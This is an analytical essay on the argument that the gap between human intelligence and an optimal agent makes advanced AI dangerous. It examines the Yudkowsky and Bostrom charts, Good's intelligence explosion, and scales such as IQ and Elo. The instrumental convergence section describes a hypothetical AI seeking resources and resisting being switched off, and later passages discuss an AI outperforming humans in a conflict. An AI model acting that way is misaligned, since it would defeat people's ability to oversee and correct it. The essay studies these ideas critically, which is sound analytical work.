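# The gap between human intelligence and an optimal artificial agent, and its role in arguments for AI danger

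## The argument and its premises

The gap between human intelligence and an optimal artificial agent is the distance, on some scale of ability, between the most able people and the best performance any agent could reach. A well-known argument for the danger of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) depends on this gap. Its proponents hold that the difference between a dull person and a genius is small, that the best possible agent would be far more able than either, and that a machine anywhere near that level could overpower humanity.

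### The two charts

Many readers first encounter the argument through a picture that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, drew in a 2008 blog post, *My Childhood Role Model*, which the site Read the Sequences reproduces. The post contrasts two charts, each a horizontal line with names along it.

Yudkowsky attributes the first chart to "some academics who talk about transhumanism", an observation he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. It evenly spaces a mouse, a chimp, a village idiot, an average human, a college professor, a transhuman (a person whom technology has improved beyond the ordinary) and Einstein along a line. Four of the six intervals lie between the village idiot and Einstein, so humans take up most of the line. Oddly, the transhuman comes before Einstein. On Yudkowsky's own chart, the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot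 and Einstein are crowded near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right with nobody on it.

Yudkowsky puts the village idiot next to Einstein because their brains are anatomically alike. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are minor compared with those between either man and a chimpanzee. He is therefore measuring distance "in the space of brain designs". When he showed this arrangement at the 2006 Singularity Summit, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter told him that it seemed wrong, and that Einstein belonged "way off on the right".

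Yudkowsky gives less support for the empty right-hand part of the line. He fills it with science-fiction examples such as the Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet, and admits that this is generalising from fictional evidence. His one argument that doesn't rely on fiction is that evolution shaped the human brain for hunting deer and arguing over the meat, so it does physics badly. People need their full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This is a fair reason to expect some room above Einstein, but it doesn't establish how much, and neither chart has units.

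### From Good to Bostrom

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about AI danger, cites a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing expected thinking machines to "outstrip our feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control. The usual starting point for the argument is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), by the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. This process is now usually called recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI,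 which then does more of that research.

Good's paper is partly a warning, but it opens by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Its most famous sentence calls the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) quotes the sentence without the proviso, while the passage that Bookmate excerpts from philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* keeps it.

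Good's argument also makes no use of the village idiot. It requires a machine that designs machines better than the best human designer does, and it doesn't depend on how much people differ from one another. Yudkowsky added the claim that the human range is narrow, and Bostrom took it up. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes human minds as a "small and fairly tight cluster" in the space of all possible minds. His example is the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill, whose brains an observer might be unable to tell apart. He grants in a footnote that differences which look small can be functionally profound, which is a large concession because an argument about danger has to be about function.

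In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom repeats that a dumb and a clever person have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted on organism.earth). According to Brundage's review of the book, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015), Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence. In his anatomical passage, Yudkowsky compared the human range with the distance down to the chimpanzee. Bostrom instead compares it with the distance up to a machine that nobody has built, so no facts about brains could settle his comparison.

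In his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom redrew the charts for a larger public and showed AI moving along the line. It starts at zero intelligence and, after many years of hard work, perhaps reaches the level of a mouse. This turns the chart into a forecast, because a short distance along the line now suggests a short time. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the case for danger to general readers again in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

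### Terms

Writers in this debate use "intelligence" to mean something more specific than cleverness or learning. Bostrom uses it to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which leaves out wisdom and moral insight. Capability is what a system can do on given tasks. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes against opposition. It depends on resources, access and allies as well as on intelligence, so a brilliant prisoner may have less power than a mediocre government minister.

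Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a typical person on most cognitive tasks. A superintelligence is a system far more capable than humans on nearly all of them, but "than humans" is ambiguous. Good compared his machine with any one man, however clever. Other writers compare the machine with large groups of people, or with everyone at once. This is a much higher standard, since a machine could outthink Einstein and still be far less capable than the world's physicists working together. Usage can vary widely even within one paper. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) models his definition of an "intelligent machine" on Good's but requires only that it be on a par with humans in many of their intellectual activities, which is close to AGI. A few pages earlier, he writes of a system more intelligent than the whole human species.

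The human range is the spread of ability from the least to the most able people, on one task or in general. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance on a task and the best possible performance. An optimal agent is one that no other agent can beat on a stated measure, averaged over a stated set of tasks. The best-known definition is computer scientist Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical ideal that no computer can run exactly.

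### The five premises

With these terms the argument comes apart into five premises.

1. The human range is narrow compared with the range of possible minds.
2. An optimal agent would stand far above the human range.
3. Machines can come close enough to that optimum to leave humans far behind.
4. A large lead in intelligence gives a large lead in power.
5. An AI that had such a lead, and goals that conflict with ours, would be catastrophic.

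None of these premises follows from the one before it. A narrow human range could lie anywhere on the line, including at the top. In noughts and crosses, practically every adult who has thought about the game can force a draw, so the human range is narrow and there is no headroom. Getting from the first premise to the second requires some reason to think that people are far from the top. Chalmers (2010), a philosopher's defence of Good's argument, offers the modest reason that, on the face of it, human processing is unlikely to be even close to the limits of what is physically possible. He claims only that this is unlikely, and physical limits on processing differ from limits on performance at a task.

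Even if an optimum exists, it may be unreachable. In 2015 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Brundage quotes, saw good mathematical reasons why research might one day hit "a kind of wall", because the complexity of problems grows exponentially. He suggested that human intelligence might face the same wall, in which case machines would be about as smart as people but have much faster access to knowledge. He offered this as a hypothesis and said that nobody knew enough to make more than informed guesses.

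Bostrom's *Superintelligence* uses an analogy to argue that greater intelligence leads to power: just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, our fate would depend on a superintelligent machine. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected, in a review quoted in the discussion post *Superintelligence 8*, that Bostrom credits a comparatively small increase in brain size and complexity with humanity's spectacular gain in power, but ignores the much larger increase that came before humans and brought no such gain. If Davis is right, the gorilla comparison shows that greater intelligence sometimes brings an enormous gain in power, but doesn't show when to expect one.

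### What the gap leaves out: goals

The fifth premise is conditional. It describes what would happen if an AI with a great lead had goals that conflict with ours, so someone can accept all five premises without accepting that such an AI is likely. Showing that it is likely requires a separate claim about goals, which can't be derived from the size of the gap. Yudkowsky writes in a footnote to the 2013 paper that whether it is good or bad for an AI to attain great power depends strictly on its goal system, and that a very rapid rise in its intelligence would be neither inevitably good nor necessarily bad.

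Bostrom tries to fill this hole in the argument with two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on its final goals (the things it wants for their own sake). Brundage gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose only aim is to count the blades of grass in a yard, which would be implausible in a human but is not contradictory. The thesis rules out the idea that enough intelligence would by itself make a machine good, but it does no more than that, because it allows a benevolent superintelligence as readily as a grass-counting one. Bostrom also notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible and does not imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice.

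The argument derives the possibility of conflict from the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. These include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals and acquiring resources. An agent that only wants to calculate digits of pi can calculate more of them if it has more computers and nobody switches it off. People want to keep the computers and the ability to switch the agent off, so a conflict could arise even if the agent bore them no ill will. How probable such a conflict is depends on how developers train AI systems and what those systems come to pursue, which a comparison of intelligence levels does not show.

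### Width, space above and crossing time

Readers often take three claims from the charts: that the human range is narrow, that there is a great deal of space above it, and that AI will cross the human range quickly. Yudkowsky's drawing shows only the first two. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, notes that some people infer the third from the first. They reason that if humans occupy a narrow band, little development effort separates a machine at the village idiot's level from one at Einstein's, so progress will seem very fast when it reaches human level.

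The width of the human range and the amount of space above it are independent. In noughts and crosses, the range is narrow and there is no space above it. A wide range with a lot of space above it is also coherent, and is consistent with what AI Impacts argues. AI Impacts claims that the human range is large relative to the space *below* it, as measured by performance on tasks people care about, which contradicts the left-hand part of Yudkowsky's chart. It explicitly does not address how far intelligence could go above human level. Someone could accept everything AI Impacts writes, move Einstein well to the right as Hofstadter wanted, and still believe that the line continues far beyond him. The first premise would then be false, but the other four could all be true.

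Crossing time depends on effort, and similarity of design is a poor guide to effort. AI Impacts gives the example of a brain-dead person, whose brain often has much the same architecture as a living person's. This does not imply that an AI which matched the first would need only a little more work to match the second. Similarly, breaking a random part makes a machine worse, but that does not mean that adding a random part would make it better or that the machine was easy to design.

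Draughts (checkers) shows that the claims can be separate, because machines crossed the human range slowly even though the game has a low ceiling. By AI Impacts' account, a 1952 program could challenge a respectable amateur, and some forty years later, in 1994, the program Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player ever. Researchers solved the game in 2007, so the limit of possible play is known. One board game proves little about intelligence in general, and AI Impacts concedes that most of its examples are board games.

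Yudkowsky's 2013 paper can also be used to show this independence, because it sets out three speeds that are all compatible with his chart. He borrows the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to in a pile of uranium. The reaction grows by itself if *k* is above one and dies away if it is below one. Applied to AI, *k* stands for the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is how much further improvement an AI gets by using its improved thinking to improve itself.

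If *k* is below one, the result is what Yudkowsky calls an "intelligence fizzle". For example, if an amount of work *w* brings a gain of only log(*w*), reinvesting the gain brings log(*w* + log(*w*)), and so on. With *w* at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the successive values are about 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915, so the process has stalled by the third round. In Yudkowsky's scenario for this case, engineers can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of such AIs accomplish only logarithmically more than one, and building them is not worth the cost. No AI surpasses the human range, even though the space above it may be vast.

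When *k* is slightly above one, the result is "combustion": AI gradually takes over the world's mental work and growth speeds up, but people have some chance to react because no single AI contributes more than a tiny fraction of total progress. Good's explosion follows only when *k* is well above one and the AI can reinvest quickly, for instance by rewriting its own software or acquiring more hardware. An AI could then pass through even a wide human range in a short time. Decades of slow progress in board games would be weak evidence against this, since the improvement would come from a different source. Yudkowsky's chart fits all three cases equally well. What he conceded in 2025 concerned how long AI takes to cross the human range, which the chart doesn't show.

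## What scale the gap is measured on

A ranking shows which of two agents is more intelligent, but not how far apart they are. A mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot, Einstein and a future machine could be ranked in the same order whatever the distances between them. Yudkowsky's chart is meant to show that the space to the right of Einstein is much larger than the space between him and the village idiot. Comparing those spaces requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in number represent equal differences in the thing measured. On the Celsius scale, for example, the difference between 10 and 20 degrees is the same as the difference between 20 and 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is not the absence of heat. Calling one agent "twice as intelligent" as another would require a scale that also has a true zero.

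People's achievements aren't enough to determine how much they differ in intelligence. Suppose a few physicists make most of the great discoveries. They may be only slightly more intelligent than their colleagues, if slight differences in intelligence have enormous effects in physics, or they may be vastly more intelligent, if discoveries rise in proportion to intelligence. Unless someone can measure intelligence other than by its results, these are two descriptions of the same facts. Yudkowsky's chart fits the first description, and Hofstadter's objection that Einstein belongs far to the right fits the second.

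### IQ

IQ, the obvious candidate for a scale, ranks people but doesn't show how much more intelligent one person is than another. A tester gives the same questions to a large sample of people, ranks their results, and converts each rank into a number so that the numbers follow a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. A score of 130 means that about 98% of the population did worse. The conversion puts 15 points between the 50th percentile and the 84th, and another 15 between the 84th and the 98th, but nothing in the procedure shows that these two steps represent equal differences in ability. IQ also has no true zero, so a score of 140 doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70.

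The IQ scale also has nobody to compare a machine with above about 195, the score the bell curve predicts for the highest scorer in a population of eight billion. An IQ of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above the average, a level the curve assigns to roughly one person in 10^784. No test could establish that a machine ranked that high, so "a machine with an IQ of 1,000" doesn't describe any level of ability.

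IQ scores are hard to interpret for machines, even in the ordinary human range. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) note that language models already beat the human average on IQ tests, and that this plainly does not make them AGI. Among people, skill at such puzzles may go along with wider abilities, but that is at best a correlation within one species, and a machine with a different design can have the skill without those abilities.

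### Elo ratings and playing strength

Chess offers firmer ground, because games have results. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, predicts a player's average score from the ratings of the two opponents:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here *d* is the player's rating lead, and a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. Equal ratings give an expected score of 0.5. A lead of 200 raises it to about 0.76, a lead of 400 to 0.91 (ten-to-one odds), and a lead of 800 to 0.99.

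The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic quantity. In the Bradley-Terry model, which underlies the system, every player has a strength, and the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. A player with Elo rating *R* has strength 10^(*R*/400), so every 400 points multiply strength by ten. Ord uses this to correct papers that describe chess programs as improving "only" linearly. The programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but their odds of beating a fixed opponent have risen exponentially, and Ord thinks it is unclear which description is better.

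The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of scale. For example, a beginner might have an Elo rating of 800, a human champion 2800 and a chess engine (a chess-playing program) 3600. In Elo points, the human range is 2,000 and the engine's lead over the champion is 800, or 0.4 times the human range. In strength, the beginner has 10^2, the champion 10^7 and the engine 10^9, so the human range is just under 10 million and the engine's lead is 990 million, or about 99 times the human range. Expected scores against a fixed opponent give two more ratios.

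| How ability is counted | Beginner | Champion | Engine | Engine's lead as a multiple of the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 800 | 2800 | 3600 | 0.4 |
| Strength | 100 | 10 million | 1 billion | 99 |
| Expected score against the champion | 0.00001 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Expected score against the beginner | 0.5 | 0.99999 | 0.9999999 | 0.00002 |

All four rows describe the same three players. Someone drawing Yudkowsky's chart for chess could use the strength row, while someone who thought the champion was nearly at the top could use the expected scores against the beginner, since the champion and the engine both win practically every one of those games.

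Elo is better than the scale of strength for a drawing on a line, because Elo gaps add up. A player rated 1800 is halfway between the beginner and the champion, which means that he beats the beginner at odds of about 316 to one and the champion beats him at the same odds. On the scale of strength, he would be only a third of one per cent of the way from the beginner to the champion, although a beginner has almost no chance against him. But adding Elo gaps relies on the assumption that odds multiply, so that if Anna beats Ben ten to one and Ben beats Carl ten to one, Anna beats Carl a hundred to one. Nobody checks this with games between players who are far apart, since confirming that a champion beats a beginner at 100,000 to one would take several hundred thousand games.

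### Engines play in their own pool

The engine's rating of 3600 is less reliable than the champion's 2800. The CEGT ranking of chess engines, posted in February (Schüle 2026, *CEGT*), gave Stockfish 18 a rating of 3612 on one processor, based on games between engines. The chess website Lichess tells its users that ratings only compare players within the same pool, and the CEGT pool contains no humans. *SSDF Ratings are 100% accurate* (Silver 2004) quotes the computer-chess researcher Guy Haworth as saying that people see "Elo" on both human and computer lists and compare the numbers, even though Elo is only the scale used, not the quantity measured.

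Other pools give different ratings. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess with shuffled starting positions. Stefan Pohl (2026), in *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist*, fixes Stockfish 17.1 at 3854 and calculates the other ratings from that. He calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because he holds that no human or realistic Elo numbers exist for engines stronger than humans.

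Pohl's list also shows that the gaps between engines depend on how the games are scored. His sixteen engines played 120,000 games from openings that favour White, so White won about half of the games, Black won fewer than one in a hundred and the rest were draws. When he scores each game separately, the top engine is 209 points ahead of the bottom one. He also scores the same games in pairs, in which each engine plays White once and the engine that does better over the two games wins the pair. Scored this way, the gap is 519 points.

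The forum thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems* gives a rough conversion to human ratings, which multiplies the engine rating by 0.70 and adds 840. The poster warns against extrapolating beyond the data, so it is a rule of thumb at most. It converts an engine rating of 3600 to 3360. This reduces the engine's lead to 0.28 of the human range in Elo, and from 99 times the human range to about 24 times in strength. The uncertain calibration changes the ratio by a factor of about four at most, but switching from Elo to strength changes it by a factor of nearly 250.

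### A threshold defined by a gap

Forecasters use definitions that depend on the choice of scale, even though they seem to set a fixed threshold. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines ASI as a system whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The definition's wording allows the gap to be measured in either Elo points or strength, and the two scales give different thresholds for superintelligent chess. Suppose the median chess professional has an Elo rating of 2400 and the best human 2800. The gap is 400 points, and adding twice the gap to the champion's rating gives a threshold of 3600. Strength rises tenfold with every 400 Elo points, so the median professional has a strength of 1 million and the champion 10 million. On this scale the gap is 9 million and the threshold is 28 million,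 which corresponds to an Elo rating of about 2979. A player rated 3600 would score 99% against the champion, whereas a player rated 2979 would score 74%.

The AI Futures Project measures the gap in standard deviations, much as an IQ test does, rather than in Elo or strength. It finds what percentile of the human population the AI would reach and converts that to a point on a bell curve. Since an AI that beats every living person has no ordinary percentile, the forecasters imagine an unlimited number of people produced by the same process as the real ones, as if from parallel Earths. They also redefine the "median professional" as the median person among everyone who took the SAT, an American university entrance test, if all of them had trained for the job. This keeps the threshold from shifting with the size and quality of each profession.

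This makes the definition precise but extends it far beyond any data. If the best human is one in a million, that person stands about 4.75 standard deviations above the median, and ASI begins at about 14.3. On the bell curve, fewer than one person in 10^45 would reach that level. A different curve could be an equally good fit for everyone who has ever lived, yet put the threshold elsewhere. The forecasters also tie the definition to work. Their ASI could automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, at the required level, after three months of preparation with a large technology company's resources. The list of jobs gives readers something to check, but the required level still depends on the curve.

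### What survives a change of scale

Ord is mainly interested in growth, where the same problem arises. Let *A* be some measure of an AI's capability and *B* be the logarithm of *A*. If *A* grows exponentially, *B* grows by the same amount each year, so whether progress counts as speeding up can depend on which measure is used. Ord notes that many recent models of recursive self-improvement avoid this problem by measuring how efficiently AI uses computing power. He calls what these models describe an efficiency explosion, and says that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion.

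One feature of growth does carry over between measures. If *A* would pass every finite level by a certain date, so would its logarithm. Ord shows that this holds for any two measures that can only grow without limit together. Some natural pairs don't meet this condition, such as accuracy and the average number of tasks a system completes between mistakes. A system that does 99% of its tasks correctly makes a mistake about once in 100 tasks, and at 99.9% it makes one in 1,000. As accuracy approaches 100%, the average run without a mistake approaches infinity. A system above 99% therefore has less than one percentage point left to gain in accuracy, but its average run can still grow without limit.

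Ord thinks that the "time horizon", a widely used measure of AI progress, behaves somewhat like the length of the run. METR, which tests AI models, reports this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. An infinite time horizon would mean only that a model does the benchmark's kind of computer work with perfect reliability at any length. The model might still learn from new experience less well than a person does, and another system might do much harder work of the same kind.

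Some facts don't depend on the choice of scale. The players are in the same order in every row of the chess table. The engine's expected score against the champion is also 0.99 in every row, since it is a prediction about results. Nor does the scale affect whether a system has completed a task, such as proving a given theorem.

The odds of winning depend on what counts as a contest. The player rated 2979 takes 74% of the points against the champion. If there were no draws, the same player would win a best-of-25 match about 99.5% of the time. An advantage that looks modest in a single contest can become nearly decisive if the contest repeats often enough and the loser cannot adapt between rounds.

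This matters more for some of the five premises than for others. The claim that the human range is narrow compared with the range of possible minds is a comparison of distances, so it isn't definitely true or false until someone specifies a scale. Defenders of the claim that an optimal agent would stand far above people can avoid distances by restating it as a claim about how often such an agent would win or what it could do that no person can.

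### More than one dimension

Some critics reject the idea of a single scale, however its marks are spaced. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) objects to the way Bostrom graphs intelligence along one dimension, from a small animal up to a genius, "almost as if intelligence were a sound level in decibels". Such a graph makes it easy to imagine intelligence rising further. On his site, The Technium, Kelly concludes that because intelligence has many dimensions, "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

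Even if intelligence has many dimensions, an agent that beats people on every one is more intelligent than they are under any sensible way of combining the dimensions. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a blog post from the research centre Princeton CITP, accepts the many dimensions for the sake of argument and replies with an example from baseball. Playing centre field takes running, throwing, hitting and other skills, but every professional centre fielder is vastly better at it than the blogger because they are all better at every component. A reader's comment under the post points out that the analogy is limited because everybody knows the component skills of a centre fielder, while nobody has a comparable list for intelligence.

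*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a list. Its ten broad abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on how people's scores on different tests correlate. Each ability counts for 10% of the total, and 100% means matching a well-educated adult. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 3 points out of 10 for speed, and none for storing new long-term memories.

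The total depends heavily on weighting the ten abilities equally. If memory storage counted for half of the total and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32%. If only knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning counted, it would score 90%. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more generally that for any formula that yields a single score for general intelligence, another formula that is about as plausible will yield a very different one. The Legg-Hutter score, a mathematical definition of intelligence, also depends on a choice of weights, since it gives simpler environments more weight.

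Yet in the same data, no choice of weights puts GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, which scored higher on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three. Comparing machines with people is harder. The scores stop at the level of a well-educated adult, so they give a model no extra credit for superhuman mathematics and cannot measure a gap above the human range. The results also predate the AI systems of 2026. But the uneven profile fits what Chilson and Schwitzgebel call "strange intelligence", a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities that no person has. When two minds have such different profiles, there may be no definite answer to which is more intelligent.

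Even a complete list of abilities might measure the wrong thing. Ord cites the AI researcher François Chollet, who argued in 2019 that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills. It is capability relative to inputs such as training data, computing power and the knowledge designers build in. On this definition, a machine could be far more capable than any human and still be less intelligent than a child, because it needed much more input to learn. Similarly, if two programs both reach a chess rating of 2800, one after ten thousand practice games and the other after ten million, they are equally good at chess but the first is more intelligent.

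In an argument about danger, a capability that a machine already has matters even if the machine learned it inefficiently. A chess engine that needed far more practice games than a human can still beat the human. Efficiency matters more when there are few chances to practise. A machine that needed millions of attempts to learn how to defeat a government would not get them, so it could learn only if skills from other tasks carried over or if it could practise in an accurate simulation.

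### The tasks that matter in a conflict

Someone who believes that AI is dangerous can concede that intelligence has no single scale and still keep most of the argument. According to the Princeton reply to Kelly, a superintelligence need not be like us or without limit, and "only needs to outperform us". In a conflict, it would not need to do so at everything. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote Bostrom's example of bats, which interpret sonar better than people do but are not feared for it. If a machine were better than any human organisation at breaking into computers, persuading people and planning, its poor musical judgement would not protect us.

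This reply is a good one, but it replaces one large claim with many smaller ones. Its defenders have to say which tasks would decide a conflict, then show for each that it is possible to outperform the best humans and that a machine could do so. Placing Einstein on a single scale of intelligence doesn't help show any of this. They also have to consider how the tasks combine. An agent carrying out a plan over months has to keep track of what it has done, so a severe weakness in memory could waste a great advantage in reasoning.

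On the other hand, a weakness by human standards need not be a weakness in practice. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately test underlying abilities, because a system might complete a broader task by working around a weakness. For example, a model that cannot store new memories might keep written notes. Their approach makes sense for judging whether a machine has the abilities of an educated adult, but in a conflict it would not matter whether the machine needed notes to carry out its plan.

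## How wide the human range is

The first premise, that the human range is narrow compared with the range of possible minds, rests mostly on the similarity of human brains. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both point out that a dull person and a genius have nearly identical brains. The physicist Stephen Hsu (2014) gives DNA figures consistent with this in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*. Two people differ at about one position in 1,000, while a human and a chimpanzee differ at about one in 100. By that count, the genetic difference between two people is about a tenth of that between a human and a chimpanzee.

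But as Hsu himself notes, relatively few genetic changes can make a significant difference to cognitive ability. If changes at one position in 100 separate physicists from chimpanzees, changes at one in 1,000 might separate good physicists from hopeless ones. The similarity of human brains supports the premise only if similar brains perform similarly, so the premise needs evidence about performance.

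### Ratios between people

The psychologist David Wechsler, who later devised widely used IQ tests, collected measurements of body and mind from about ninety studies in *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935) and compared the second-best person in every thousand with the second-worst. Stephenson (1936), reviewing the book, lists some of the ratios: 1.86 for pulse rate, 2.02 for the high jump, 2.50 for sorting cards and 3.81 for a difficult learning test. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues from Wechsler's work that the human range is quite narrow, since there is no obvious reason why the ratios should be two or three rather than ten or a hundred.

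Stephenson objected that the ratio depends on the units. University College London gave about 400 applicants a year an intelligence test with scores from 50 to 400, a ratio of eight. He thought a test with more questions would widen the gap further, because slow candidates would still finish hardly any. Some of Wechsler's ratios also have no clear meaning. He gives 2.30 for IQ, which has no true zero, and 1.04 for body temperature, a ratio that would be closer to 1.005 if measured from absolute zero.

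In *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, a more recent post on the forum LessWrong, tickybob (2025) tries to express the human range in terms of the number of neurons. The estimate starts from the finding that differences in brain volume account for 5 to 15% of the variation in intelligence test scores. It uses volume as a stand-in for the number of neurons, and calculates how much that number would have to vary to account for all of the variation. At the 5% figure, the standard deviation of the number of neurons would have to be 4.47 times as large (one divided by the square root of 0.05), which raises it from 17% of the average to 76%. The most able person among ten billion should be about 6.5 standard deviations above the average, and would therefore have the equivalent of 1 + 0.76 × 6.5, or about six times the average number of neurons.

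The author calls this a toy model, and it breaks down at the lower end. A person 1.3 standard deviations below the average would have no neurons, and about 9% of the population would have a negative number. A commenter suggests that the components of intelligence may multiply rather than add, so that a serious fault in any one of them ruins overall intelligence. That would avoid negative neuron counts, but it would also stretch the upper end of the range, so a factor of six would no longer follow.

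### The case for a wide range

AI Impacts instead looks at what people achieve. Its page cites research by the physicist William Shockley for the claim that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive, who were also the most numerous. But Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, reports that some people publish at least fifty times as fast as others, a far bigger difference than in running a mile or speaking quickly. Even fifty may be too low if the comparison includes everyone, since Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, describes a typical laboratory of the kind Shockley studied where more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years.

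AI Impacts also cites a year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, in which a third of the entrants scored zero and somebody scored 100. According to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, 4,335 students entered in December 2025. The median score was 2 out of 120, the average was about 10 and the winner scored 110. These students chose to spend six hours on hard mathematics, so the median for all adults would presumably be zero.

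AI Impacts adds that on most tasks, people range from complete incapacity to world-class skill. Even at recognising a cat, some people do only slightly better than they would in a coma. Physical abilities vary too, and the fastest runners cover 100 metres in half the time mediocre runners take, and a mile in a quarter of the time.

AI Impacts concludes from the large multiples that the distance from mediocre to genius is many times the distance from mediocre down to nothing. If a mediocre researcher writes one paper and the best writes ten, nine papers separate them, and only one separates the mediocre researcher from zero. This conclusion depends on measuring distance as a difference in the number of papers. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the mediocre researcher is a factor of ten below the best but infinitely far above zero.

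The Putnam scores similarly depend on how hard the organisers make the problems. Nearly everybody would get full marks if they set long division and zero if they set only unsolved problems, and in either case the human range would seem to vanish.

AI Impacts says it isn't clear how common such large multiples are, or how far they reflect general cognitive ability. Much of the spread could come from non-cognitive skills, a mixture of largely unrelated mental skills, or learning. Putnam winners, for example, have usually practised for years. AI Impacts also points out that people who work in a field are mostly above average at it already. This suggests that ability varies more across the whole population than among professionals, but it also means that nobody has measured the whole population at research.

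Wechsler's figures have the same weakness, because he treated "capacity" as another word for present ability. In *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, a post on the site Genetics and Human Agency, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer compares this to confusing the size of a car's boot with the number of suitcases now in it. Tests measure present ability, so two people with very different scores might have been much closer if they had received the same education, or further apart if both had trained to their limits.

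### Small differences that multiply

Wechsler and Shockley may both be right, because they measured different things. Sorting cards is fairly simple, whereas publishing a paper takes ideas, knowledge, persistence and time, and lacking any of them can prevent publication. Gwern suggests that these factors multiply, so modest differences in each could produce enormous differences in output.

How many ingredients this takes depends on whether the same people are good at all of them. Suppose the best person in a thousand is 2.5 times as good as the worst at each ingredient. If the best person at one is also the best at the others, four ingredients give a ratio of 2.5^4, or 39, and five give 98, so Shockley's fifty-fold difference needs only four or five. If the ingredients are independent, hardly anyone is at the top in all of them, and the ratio grows much more slowly. With *n* independent ingredients,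 each following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the ratio is 2.5 raised to the square root of *n*, so reaching fifty takes about 18 ingredients. Real abilities lie between these two cases, since people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others.

If research works this way, people differ only a little in each ingredient but widely in output. Arguments about danger depend on output, and by that measure the first premise looks weak. But the same multiplication helps the second premise. A machine 2.5 times as good as the best human at each of five ingredients would have about 98 times the output, without being astonishingly good at any one of them.

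### Broken rocket cars

People with nearly identical brains can perform very differently if some of the brains contain more faults. AI Impacts gives this explanation on its page, and Katja Grace develops it on the group's blog in *Making or breaking a thinking machine* (2015). She proposes that the smartest humans could be better instances of the same design as other people, without having a better design.

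Her analogy is a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can drive at hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. The owner is building his own car, which is still slower than the slowest of these. Because the cars are so similar, he expects his to be racing along soon after it reaches two miles an hour. He is wrong because a slow rocket car with a broken fuel tank already contains almost all the design work of a fast one. Repairing it takes an afternoon, while getting from the first car that could exceed two miles an hour to a rocket car took about two centuries.

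In people, the broken parts would be harmful mutations. Hot Air's *From studying intelligence to studying stupidity* (2012) reproduces an article describing this idea. Natural selection long ago gave practically everyone the same genes for building a large, clever brain, but one person might carry 500 mutations and another 1,000. Most have no effect, but those that do are usually harmful, just as a random change to a working engine usually is.

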